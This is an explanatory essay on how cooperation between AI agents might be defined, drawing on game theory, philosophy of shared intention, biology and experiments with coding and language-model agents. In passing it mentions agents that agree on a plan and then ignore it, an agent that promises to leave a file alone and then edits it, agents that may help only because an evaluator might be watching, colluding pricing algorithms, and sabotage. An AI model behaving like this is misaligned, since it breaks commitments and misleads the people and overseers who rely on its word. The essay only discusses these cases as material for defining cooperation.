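# What "cooperation" means between artificial agents, and why it is hard to define

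## The games and ideas that a definition of cooperation starts from

Researchers in computer science, game theory and AI safety study cooperation between artificial agents, but they have no agreed definition of it. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, usually a program or an AI model. These agents already write software, set prices and bargain alongside one another, and many researchers want them to do so cooperatively.

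A programming experiment illustrates the difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate jobs in the same codebase, as if each agent worked for a different developer. Some of the jobs were complementary. For example, agent A might write a lookup function while agent B wrote the code that called it, and the two pieces would work together only if both agents chose the same data format. Pairs running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 57% of the complementary jobs, although neither agent knew the other existed, while a single agent given both jobs succeeded on 86%. On jobs that required conflicting edits to the same code, the pairs succeeded on 16% and the single agent on 62%.

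In more than half of the complementary jobs, then, two agents split the work, produced parts that fitted, and served both developers. Was that cooperation? Someone who says no will probably point out that neither agent knew about the other, so neither can have been trying to help. Someone else may reply that only the result counts, and it was good. A stricter judge could ask whether either agent gave anything up for the other's sake, or whether the pair would do as well with different partners. These criteria lead to different definitions, which cover different cases. Success on the task doesn't establish whether the agents cooperated, either. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *COOP²* that a group of agents may finish a task through individual effort alone, and may fail at one despite partly effective cooperation.

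### Why researchers want a definition

Training is the most direct reason to define cooperation. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, so if they want cooperative agents, they need a measure of cooperation. The agents will learn whatever that measure rewards. If it rewards plain generosity, they will learn to let others take advantage of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason, because hardly anyone would deploy an agent that gives way to every exploiter. The call also seeks definitions and metrics for testing AI systems, since testing requires a criterion too.

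Lawmakers may also want to promote cooperation in some settings and forbid it in others. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of pricing. Customers generally gain when firms compete, so cooperation between two firms' pricing algorithms is collusion, and a rule against it has to specify what the algorithms must not do.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two small games

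Many proposed definitions use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by one agent's preferences. Those preferences need not be selfish. If an agent cares about whales, its payoff goes up when whales do well. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

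The best-known game in this literature is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story that goes with it, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing against the other, and each must stay silent or confess without knowing the other's choice. Below, C stands for silence and D for confession. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, followed by the column player's.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
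| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player chooses C, the row player gets 3 for C and 5 for D. If the column player chooses D, the row player gets 0 for C and 1 for D. D gives a higher payoff either way, and the same reasoning holds for the column player, so two players who each pursue their own payoff both choose D and get 1 each. Mutual D is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but mutual C would be a Pareto improvement because both players would get 3. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the dilemma arises whenever exploiting the other player (5 here) yields more than mutual C (3), mutual C yields more than mutual D (1), and mutual D yields more than being exploited (0).

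The other game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The economist Robert Aumann used these payoffs in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) to ask whether an agreement to play the better equilibrium would hold. The game has two equilibria in which each hunter settles on one action. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 9 to 8. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 7 to 0. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but stag is the risky choice. A player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 9*p* from stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p* from hare. Stag has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above 7/8.

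The philosopher Brian Skyrms contrasts the two games in *The Stag Hunt*. Players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma each choose a lower payoff over a higher one, whereas in the stag hunt the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do. Two agents can therefore miss the stag even if neither is greedy. With these payoffs, they miss it if each is only 80% sure that the other will cooperate.

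Both matrices are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that cooperation is possible everywhere except under pure conflict, and that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player typically gives some pair a reason to join forces, if only against the third. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics traces a similar view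 among economists to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests.

Common-payoff games, where all agents receive the same payoff, are hard to classify. Two robots with identical goals may still reach for the same door handle and have to settle which one opens the door. Some sensible definitions count this as cooperation, while others exclude it as mere coordination.

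### Where the label "cooperate" comes from

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C usually stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". These labels are not part of the payoffs. Whoever draws the matrix adds them, and they seem natural because both players prefer mutual C to mutual D.

The number of C moves is not always a good measure of how well two players cooperate. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the order of the four payoffs stays the same, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the players meet repeatedly and take turns exploiting each other, each alternates between 7 and 0, for an average of 3.5 per round, which is more than the 3 from mutual C. An observer who counted C moves would report that the pair cooperated half the time, even though this arrangement paid both of them more than mutual C. Some authors rule out such cases by requiring mutual C to pay at least the average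 of the temptation payoff and the exploited player's payoff. The original matrix meets this condition (3 against 2.5).

The label "cooperate" is even harder to assign when a game has more than two actions. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level determines the overall quality. An agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent with the lower level, or 2 each if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, which gives the other agent a reason to drop to 5, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both choose 0 and get 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the game to show that agents whose goals almost match can still end up providing the worst possible service. The game also shows the labelling problem, because none of its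 eight actions is marked as cooperation. Choosing 7 is presumably cooperative, but it is hard to say whether an agent that chooses 5 while its partner chooses 3 is cooperating.

Researchers who study games that aren't defined by a payoff matrix have to decide for themselves which behavior counts as cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. No single action in Gathering is "defect", and Leibo and colleagues argue that the word applies to a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes) and comes in degrees. They measured how often a policy fired the beam. In their scheme, a policy that scores below one threshold counts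 as cooperating, a policy that scores above a second, higher threshold counts as defecting, and a policy in between gets no label. Beam-firing is a reasonable measure of aggression, but choosing that measure and setting the thresholds both depend on a prior idea of cooperation.

Language models add a complication because they can read the label. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs shown above, and described the game in different ways, including one in moral terms and one in terms of risk. The description changed how often GPT-5.2 played C by up to 19.3 percentage points, and how often the three other models did by less than ten. The descriptions differed in more than the names of the moves, so the shift can't be attributed to the word "cooperate" alone, but it does mean that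 such experiments partly measure a response to wording. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, a 2025 paper on how models play such games, the researchers avoided the problem by offering the models only "Option A" and "Option B" and counting B as cooperation.

Outside experiments, there is usually no payoff matrix. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoffs, the vast majority of the models chose the Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story also pushed models towards equilibrium play, by 7.7 percentage points on average across 14 models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game called Chicken. A deployed coding or purchasing agent faces a realistic situation without stated payoffs, and nobody has told it or its observers which of its possible actions counts as cooperation.

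### Outcome, conduct and disposition

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. The biologist Lee Dugatkin, writing about animals in 1998, defined cooperation as an outcome that is good for the members of a group and takes collective action to achieve. Dugatkin then noted that "to cooperate" can also describe an individual's behavior when it makes the good outcome possible, even if the others don't do their part and the outcome never happens. A player who chooses C against D in the Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperated in this second sense, but gets 0, and there is no cooperative outcome. Conversely, the coding agents that knew nothing of each other produced a good joint outcome without aiming at it.

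"Cooperation" can also refer to a trait that an agent carries from one situation to the next. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities or dispositions, which are what it tends to do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence as a capability, measured by how well an agent achieves mutual gains across many environments and with many different partners. *CooperBench* (2026) lists some of the skills involved, such as communicating intentions and negotiating solutions that suit both sides. The foundation warns in its companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, that many of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

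Other work studies dispositions, meaning what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking, which developers might reduce by changing the training data. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a scale from −3, an extreme refusal to collaborate or share, to +3, extreme over-cooperation, and distinguishes this from sociability and one-sided charity. Ability and disposition are harder to separate in practice than in a definition, because an observer often sees only a failure. When Mediratta and colleagues gave their coding agents a way to exchange messages, some agents agreed on a design and then did not follow it, which an outsider could blame on poor skill or weak commitment.

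Dafoe and colleagues, whose paper set out Cooperative AI as a field, describe problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". The field now uses this as its working description. The verb "seek" makes conduct the test, so a failed attempt qualifies and two agents that are unaware of each other do not. "Jointly improve" is less clear. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is exploiting the other, for payoffs of 5 and 0, and then switches to C, so that both get 3. The total rises from 5 to 6, but the player who switched loses 2, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. Whether it improves their joint welfare depends on how the two payoffs are combined. Dafoe and colleagues consider the problem of improving joint welfare "relatively well defined" for any given situation and set of agents. That seems right only once somebody has chosen a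 rule for combining payoffs, which the description does not include.

### Four tests for a definition

More exact definitions exist, and four tests help compare them. One test is whether a definition applies beyond games with two actions. A player in Gathering has eight actions at each of 1,000 steps, and a coding agent can write any program.

A definition should also classify clear cases correctly. It should count two players as cooperating if they understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and both choose C for the sake of the better joint result, and it should exclude behaviour that benefits others only by accident. *Microbial Primer* (West and Griffin, 2024) uses the example of elephant dung, which feeds dung beetles and gives them a place to breed, though nobody would say that elephants cooperate with beetles. Biologists can exclude this case by requiring that natural selection favoured the behaviour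 at least partly because it benefits others. A definition for artificial agents needs its own way to exclude such by-products.

A definition of cooperation should also be one that observers can check against the evidence they have. They may have a record of actions and messages, and sometimes the source code, but they seldom have the payoffs. In an experiment like that of Ye and colleagues, the payoffs are numbers that the researchers chose, and the model may or may not select its actions to increase them.

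The last test is whether the definition still gives a usable answer after the agent changes. Developers update and replace models, and users rewrite their instructions. Even a small change can greatly affect how an agent behaves. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic character in two formats, one plain and one descriptive, and had it play against a matched copy of itself. It chose C 98.2% of the time with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one, so anyone who calls GPT-5.2 cooperative has to say which of these two agents they mean.

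## Definitions based on behaviour, goals and intentions

In 1996, a panel of computer scientists at a workshop in Warwick discussed what cooperation between artificial agents is and whether an observer can recognise it from behaviour alone. They gave three incompatible answers, which were published with each side's examples in *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997).

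Franklin's definition is the broadest. It allows agents to cooperate without intending to, as long as they appear to an observer to be working together. It excludes systems whose agents have unrelated agendas, such as a system in which one program filters email while another gathers information on the web.

Doran defines cooperation by what the agents do and whose goals their actions serve. Cooperation occurs when each agent's actions meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the agents share a goal that none of them could achieve alone, and their actions tend to achieve it. The second is that the agents' actions achieve or enable other agents' goals as well as their own. The goals may be implicit, so an observer can assign a goal to a machine that has no representation of it.

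Norman defines cooperation as acting with others for a common purpose and a common benefit, where each agent intends to act together with the others. A machine that only reacts to its surroundings has no such intention, even if its designers have fitted it well to its task. Franklin and Doran accept every case that Norman accepts, such as two airlines that agree to link their routes, and disagree only about cases that Norman rejects.

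### The panel's examples under each definition

In one of the panel's examples, a group of robots gathers pucks, although no robot plans to do so. Each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and leaves in another direction. In another, two robots build separate towers, each in its own colour, and one hands the other a brick of the colour it needs.

Norman gave the example of a lorry that moves to the inside lane of a motorway as a car comes up behind it. The car's driver takes this as a courtesy, but the lorry driver may not have noticed the car and may just be heading for the next exit. Norman also described a contract in which one agent pays another to survey a site, because the first has agreed to design a computer network but can't do the survey itself.

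The panellists gave some of the verdicts below themselves, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| Case | Franklin | Doran | Norman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots gather pucks by reflex | Yes | Yes, if an observer assigns them that goal | No |
| A robot passes a brick | Yes | Yes | No, unless the robots share a purpose |
| A lorry changes lane for its exit | Unclear | Depends on the reading | No |
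| An agent sells a site survey | Yes | Yes | No |

Under Doran's definition, whether the puck robots cooperate depends on whether an observer is willing to say that each robot has the goal of gathering pucks. If they all have that goal and each one's actions help achieve it, then each serves the others' goals as well as its own, which satisfies the helping condition. It then hardly matters whether one robot could have finished the job alone, so the requirement that no agent could succeed in isolation excludes very little.

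The lorry case is harder to classify under Doran's definition. The lorry driver reaches the exit and also lets the car pass, so one action serves both drivers' goals. Norman uses the case to argue that external behaviour is not enough to establish cooperation. Doran's wording applies to each agent, and the car does nothing for the lorry, so a strict reading excludes the pair. But Doran also gives passing a brick as an example of cooperation, though the robot that receives the brick need not do anything in return. A reading loose enough to include that example seems to include the lorry too.

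In the survey case, the agents negotiate, the surveyor knows what the survey is for, and both gain. Norman still denies that they are cooperating, because the finished network design is the customer's goal and the surveyor only wants to be paid. If both agents belonged to one organisation and did the work in pursuit of its goals, Norman would call it cooperation. The label therefore depends on who employs the surveyor, even when the messages and the survey are the same. This is a serious drawback in a definition for AI agents, many of which will buy from and sell to one another.

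Doran's approach also helps a designer work out why cooperation failed. The two tower-builders may be unable to move bricks of each other's colour, or they may be able to move them but not recognise them. They may be able to help but never choose to. Or they may pass bricks as they should but spend so long thinking about how to help that they don't finish the towers.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put language models in much the same position as the puck robots. The experiment gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes. The instructions presented this place as part of each agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the second those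 of 659838 (39), and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326. Neither had the other's number. Each saved its own sum, later found the other's among the notes, and submitted the right product.

Pairs running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 48 of 50 runs. In a follow-up, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none when the researchers gave each agent a private store that looked the same. Doran's common-goal condition fits this case almost perfectly, since both agents had to report a number that neither could work out alone, but Norman's definition doesn't obviously fit. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that none of their counts measures whether an agent wrote a note for another agent. They also found that the behaviour depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note fell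 from 50 to 1.

### What an intention to act together involves

Norman's intention requirement draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (first published in 1992), Bratman (1999) says that two people may paint a house together without cooperating, if neither knows what the other is doing, or if each knows and neither cares. By contrast, two people who sing a duet each try to respond to the other's intentions and actions, and each knows that the other is trying to do the same.

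Responding to each other is not enough for acting together. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) sets out five conditions that go further. For two people to paint a house together, each must intend that the two of them paint it. Each must intend that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other to paint. Each must intend that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they work. Each must be disposed to keep the intention if, and only if, the other keeps theirs, other things being equal. Finally, these intentions and dispositions must be largely out in the open, so that each painter can know the other has them.

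The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the condition about plans with two people painting a house. If one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't share an intention to paint the house. They may have different reasons for painting it, though, since one might want to sell the house and the other to live in it. The 1992 account also included a commitment to mutual support, which Bratman weakened to a willingness to help in at least some circumstances, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

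Bratman now presents the five conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary, since other psychological mechanisms might also make it possible. If two programs met all five, there would be a strong case that they were cooperating. The newer account doesn't support a flat exclusion like Norman's, because programs that fail some of the conditions might be cooperating in another way.

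In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr argues that shared intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. An employee can cooperate well with coworkers on an assembly line without caring about the firm's profits or knowing what the parts are for. If people share an intention because one of them has coerced the others, Salomone-Sehr denies that they are cooperating. Salomone-Sehr proposes instead that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities in ways that don't undermine any participant's agency. The paid survey would then count as cooperation, provided that neither side exploits the other. It is less clear what it would mean to undermine the agency of a program that its owner can rewrite at will.

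### Cooperation in modal logic

Computer scientists who wanted to build cooperating agents needed a more exact account of these mental states. Wooldridge and Jennings gave one in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999), using modal logic, which adds special operators to ordinary logic, in this case for an agent's beliefs and goals. They chose to describe internal states because of an example from the philosopher John Searle. People in a park run to a tree when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make the same movements because their choreography has them meet there. Only the dancers share a goal, but an observer couldn't tell this from the movements alone.

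Wooldridge and Jennings divide cooperation into four stages. It begins with recognition, when an agent sees that others could help it reach a goal. They define this potential for cooperation (PfC) for an agent *i* and a goal φ as follows:

(PfC *i* φ) = (Goal *i* φ) ∧ (Bel *i* ¬φ) ∧ ∃*g* (Bel *i* (J-Able *g* φ)) ∧ [(Unable *i* φ) ∨ (Bel *i* ∀α ((Agt α *i*) ∧ (Achieves α φ) ⇒ (Goal *i* (Doesn't α))))]

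In words, agent *i* has the goal φ and believes that φ is not yet true. There is also some group *g* that *i* believes can jointly achieve φ. Finally, either *i* can't achieve φ alone, or *i* believes it would rather not perform any of the actions by which it could. The second case covers someone who could lift a heavy box alone, but only by injuring their back. The agent must have a particular group in mind, so the formula doesn't cover an agent that broadcasts a request hoping somebody will answer. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that this requirement is probably too strict.

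In the team formation stage, the agent *i* tries to win the group's support. If it succeeds, the members mutually believe that they can achieve φ together and that each of them is committed to φ as long as *i* still has that goal. Wooldridge and Jennings do not specify why the others agree, so a paid helper could qualify if it took on the goal.

In the plan formation stage, the group has not yet decided what to do, so its members negotiate, and each makes its preferences known. The negotiation may fail, but at least one member must have proposed a course of action that it believed would work.

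Team action starts once the members jointly intend to carry out an agreed plan. Their commitment comes with a convention, a set of rules for when they may drop the commitment and how they must then treat one another. If a member comes to believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone, it must try to make sure that the whole group knows.

The model's stages make it possible to say where cooperation broke down. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, coding agents agreed on a design through messages and then didn't follow it, so they apparently got through plan formation and failed at team action. But the model is idealised. It assumes that agents don't lie about their goals, and it uses mutual belief, which means that everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on without end. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that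 no system can reach mutual belief if its messages might get lost.

The formulas also require someone to know what each agent believes and wants. This was reasonable for the symbolic programs Wooldridge and Jennings had in mind, where a designer could store beliefs and goals as explicit data. A language model's parameters contain no explicit list of beliefs and goals.

### Selection in place of intention

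Biologists who study cooperation among bacteria can't define it by intentions. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) instead require that natural selection favour the behaviour partly for its benefit to others, the same test that rules out the elephant and the dung beetles. Suppose two species of bacteria each feed on the other's waste. Each one's behaviour helps the other, so the arrangement could satisfy even a strict reading of Doran's helping condition. West and colleagues don't call it cooperation, because the benefits are by-products. It becomes cooperation if species A evolves to produce more waste because this feeds species B, which then produces more of the waste that A eats.

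Artificial agents also have histories, and Doran listed learning, evolution and deliberate design as ways they can come to cooperate. The biologists' criterion therefore has a natural counterpart for a trained agent, which is whether training reinforced the behaviour at least partly because it helped another agent.

Developers could train a self-driving lorry with a reward that depends only on its own arrival time. Training would then reinforce lane changes that take it to its exit, and any help to the cars behind would be a by-product. If the reward also rose when the traffic behind flowed freely, training would reinforce some lane changes because they help other drivers. Two lorries trained in these different ways might make the same move on the same road, but we could distinguish them by their rewards, without any theory of what a lorry intends.

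The criterion is less useful when all the agents receive the same reward, as in a common-payoff game. Helping a teammate and doing one's own job well both increase that shared reward, so training reinforces both for the same reason.

The criterion is even harder to apply to language models. Developers first train them to predict mostly human-written text, and later reward the answers that people or automated graders prefer. A model that warns another agent about a bug may never have been rewarded for helping an agent, and may be carrying over a habit that training reinforced because users liked it. In that case, a strict reading excludes the warning, because the benefit to other agents played no part in training. If help to users also counts, the warning might qualify, but someone would have to decide how similar the agent must be to those users.

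Training history also can't explain differences that arise afterwards. When Ye and colleagues changed only the format of GPT-5.2's prompt, the model went from nearly always choosing C to seldom choosing it, though its training was the same. Even complete training records might show only which behaviour earned a reward, not whether it would have earned one without the benefit to others. To find out, developers would have to retrain the model with that benefit removed, which is practical for a small agent in a simulated game but very expensive for a large language model.

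### Intention in a language model

Norman's definition applies to language models only if they can intend something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It discusses an argument that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. The survey concludes that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally.

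A language model's goals are also hard to identify in practice. Biologists can usually guess what drives an animal, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers have no comparable list for language models and disagree about whether the models have drives at all. A chatbot's behaviour offers little help, since it acts only by producing words. If it offers to help and later refuses, there may be no separate action to show which statement reflected its aims. Coding agents provide better evidence because their statements can be compared with their actions, as when an agent promises to leave a file alone and then edits it.

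The case for ascribing intentions is stronger for language agents, which combine a model with a memory and a planning procedure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a simulated town called Smallville, where agents choose what to do by observing, reflecting and planning. The surrounding program has the language model form a plan from the agent's beliefs and desires, which are also what people use to explain one another's actions. If a plan includes helping a neighbour and the agent carries it out, the plan serves some of the functions of an intention in Bratman's account.

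A behaviourist would go further and say that an intention is just a stable disposition to act in certain ways. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both dispositions to act and internal representations when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Bratman's account is partly compatible with behaviourism, because the more complicated intentions in the five conditions need not be conscious, and a person's dispositions to keep track of a partner's role and support it can be grounds for ascribing them.

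Norman's lorry example is the obvious objection to defining cooperation by behaviour. A helpful driver and an indifferent one both move to the inside lane, so a recording of the road alone can't show which is which. But a behaviourist can also compare what the drivers do in other circumstances. If the car comes up behind the lorry many miles before the exit, the helpful driver still moves over and the indifferent one probably doesn't. Similarly, the dancers would run to the tree even in sunshine, unlike the people caught in the rain.

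The same reasoning applies to the agents with the shared notes. In the digit-sum run, both agents found the store empty before they saved their results. An agent with a private store would have seen the same thing, so neither had any sign of a partner. Saving the result therefore looks more like the lorry's turn towards its exit than like a courtesy. Researchers could test for an intention to help by telling some agents that a partner needs the result and others that nobody does, then comparing how often each group saves it.

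Experiments like this rule out some motives but leave several possible. An agent that helps whenever a partner needs it may care about the partner, expect a favour in return or suspect that an evaluator is watching. Researchers can design a further test for each of these motives, but there may be others they haven't thought of.

Some researchers leave motives out. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy, a structural property of how the parts of a group relate to the whole, without attributing human-like cognition to the agents. This may be enough to tell a designer whether a team works as a unit, but it doesn't show whether any member would still help if helping left it worse off.

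## Definitions based on payoffs: private gain at the group's expense

An agent that keeps helping when it would do better by stopping seems cooperative, whatever its intentions. Some definitions therefore leave intentions out and use only each agent's payoff under each choice. In *What counts as defection?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner starts by defining the uncooperative act. Informally, a player defects when it raises its own payoff at the expense of the group.

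Turner makes this exact for any game with finitely many players. Suppose the players have a strategy profile *s*. Player *i* considers replacing its own strategy *sᵢ* with an action *a*, while the other players' strategies, written *s*₋ᵢ, stay as they are. The action *a* is a defection from *s* if two inequalities hold:

Personal gain: *Pᵢ*(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ) > *Pᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s*₋ᵢ)

Social loss: Σⱼ *αⱼPⱼ*(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ *αⱼPⱼ*(*sᵢ*, *s*₋ᵢ)

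*Pⱼ* is player *j*'s payoff, or its average payoff if any of the strategies involve chance. The weight *αⱼ*, which is zero or higher, is how much player *j* counts, and Σⱼ sums over all the players, including *i*. So the action gives player *i* a higher payoff than its current strategy does, but lowers the weighted total. Turner then defines cooperation as the players keeping to a profile even though one of them could defect from it.

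Some general results follow quickly. Nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain there by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is never a defection, because it leaves nobody worse off and no weight is negative, so the weighted total can't fall. In a common-payoff game, whatever the actor gains everyone gains, so the total can't fall there either. In a constant-sum game with equal weights, the total never changes. (With unequal weights it can. If the loser of a chess game counts for more than the winner, winning is a defection.)

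Agents can cooperate in Turner's sense only if at least one of them could defect. Two robots with identical goals that decide which of them opens a door are therefore not cooperating.

### Greed and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With equal weights and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can switch moves in four situations.

| The player's switch | The other player's move | Own payoff | Total | Defection? |
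|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | C | 3 to 5 | 6 to 5 | Yes |
| C to D | D | 0 to 1 | 5 to 2 | Yes |
| D to C | C | 5 to 3 | 5 to 6 | No |
| D to C | D | 1 to 0 | 2 to 5 | No |

The top row is the usual case: a player leaves mutual C and gains 2, while the other player loses 3. In the second row, a player who is already being exploited switches to D. That player gains 1 and the exploiter loses 4, so refusing to be exploited also counts as defection. Worse, if the exploited player keeps choosing C, the pair is keeping to a profile despite an opportunity to defect, so lasting exploitation counts as cooperation.

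*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calls the two temptations greed and fear. Greed is present if exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual C, and fear is present if mutual D gives a higher payoff than being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Most people would judge switching to D out of greed differently from switching out of fear, but Turner's inequalities treat them alike because they depend only on how much the actor gains and the group loses.

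If the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5, leaving mutual C raises the actor's payoff from 3 to 7 and the total from 6 to 7, so it doesn't count as defection. Since nobody can defect from mutual C, two players who stick to it don't count as cooperating. The only player who can defect is the one being exploited, who can switch to D and raise their own payoff from 0 to 1 while the total falls from 7 to 2. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* is among the works that exclude such games.

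Turner's definition does better with games that have no obvious cooperative move. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game of quality levels, the agent with the lower level gets a bonus. If both agents are at 7 and one drops to 6, its payoff rises from 9 to 10 and the total falls from 18 to 16, so the drop is a defection. An agent that chooses 5 while its partner chooses 3 is cooperating under this definition, because it passes up a defection. It gets 3 but could get 6 by dropping to 2, which would lower the total from 10 to 8.

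An agent that drops from 7 to 5 instead of 6 gets 9, the same as before, while the total falls to 14. Oddly, this agent has not defected, because it gains nothing, even though it does more damage than the agent that dropped to 6. A spiteful agent that accepts a loss to hurt others has not defected either. Turner's definition covers only harm that benefits the agent causing it, so anyone using it to screen agents would need a separate definition for sabotage.

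### Is hunting hare a defection?

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, neither player can defect, in the sense of gaining at the group's expense, if both players' choices are certain. If the choices match, they form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by switching alone. If they differ, either player can gain by switching, but this also raises the total payoff.

Defection becomes possible when a player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose the other player hunts stag with probability *p*. Hunting hare raises the player's own expected payoff when *p* is below 7/8. The expected total is 18*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 10*p* if the player hunts stag, and 8*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 14 − 6*p* if it hunts hare. Hunting hare therefore lowers the expected total when *p* is above 3/8, so it is a defection exactly when *p* lies between 3/8 and 7/8.

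At *p* = 0.8, for instance, choosing hare raises the player's expected payoff from 7.2 to 7.8 but cuts the total from 16 to 9.2. At *p* = 0.2, choosing hare raises the total from 10 to 12.8, because a player who hunted stag would probably have done so alone and got nothing. At *p* = 0.95, choosing hare lowers both the player's expected payoff and the total, so it is a mistake rather than a defection.

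The payoffs determine the range of probabilities in which hunting hare counts as defection. In Turner's own example, two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and if they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 1. Hunting hare is then a defection whenever *p*, the probability that the partner hunts stag, is strictly between 0 and 1/2. A player that hunts hare because its partner will probably do the same is still defecting, unless the partner is certain to hunt hare.

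Many people find this wrong, because a cautious player has not betrayed anyone. In an online exchange that Turner joined, one participant described having blamed others for defecting when they declined to join a common effort. On reflection, the participant thought the word fit poorly, because the others had just not coordinated on the same plan, and had neither taken anything nor free-ridden on anyone's work. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) similarly lists direct defection, free-riding and coordination failure separately, and describes the stag hunt as a game about coordination risk. In terms of greed and fear, the stag hunt has only fear, because a player who is sure its partner will hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare.

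Turner replied that defection in the formal sense can always occur in a stag hunt if everyone's payoff counts equally, and that much of the disagreement is about beliefs. Suppose you think we both agreed to hunt stag, but I doubt it and hunt hare. By your estimate of *p*, I gave up a better payoff and ruined the hunt, which Turner calls worse than a defection because nobody gained. By my estimate, the hunt was going to fail anyway, so I took the payoff I could still get. If your *p* is above 7/8 and mine is below 3/8, my choice is not a defection by either estimate.

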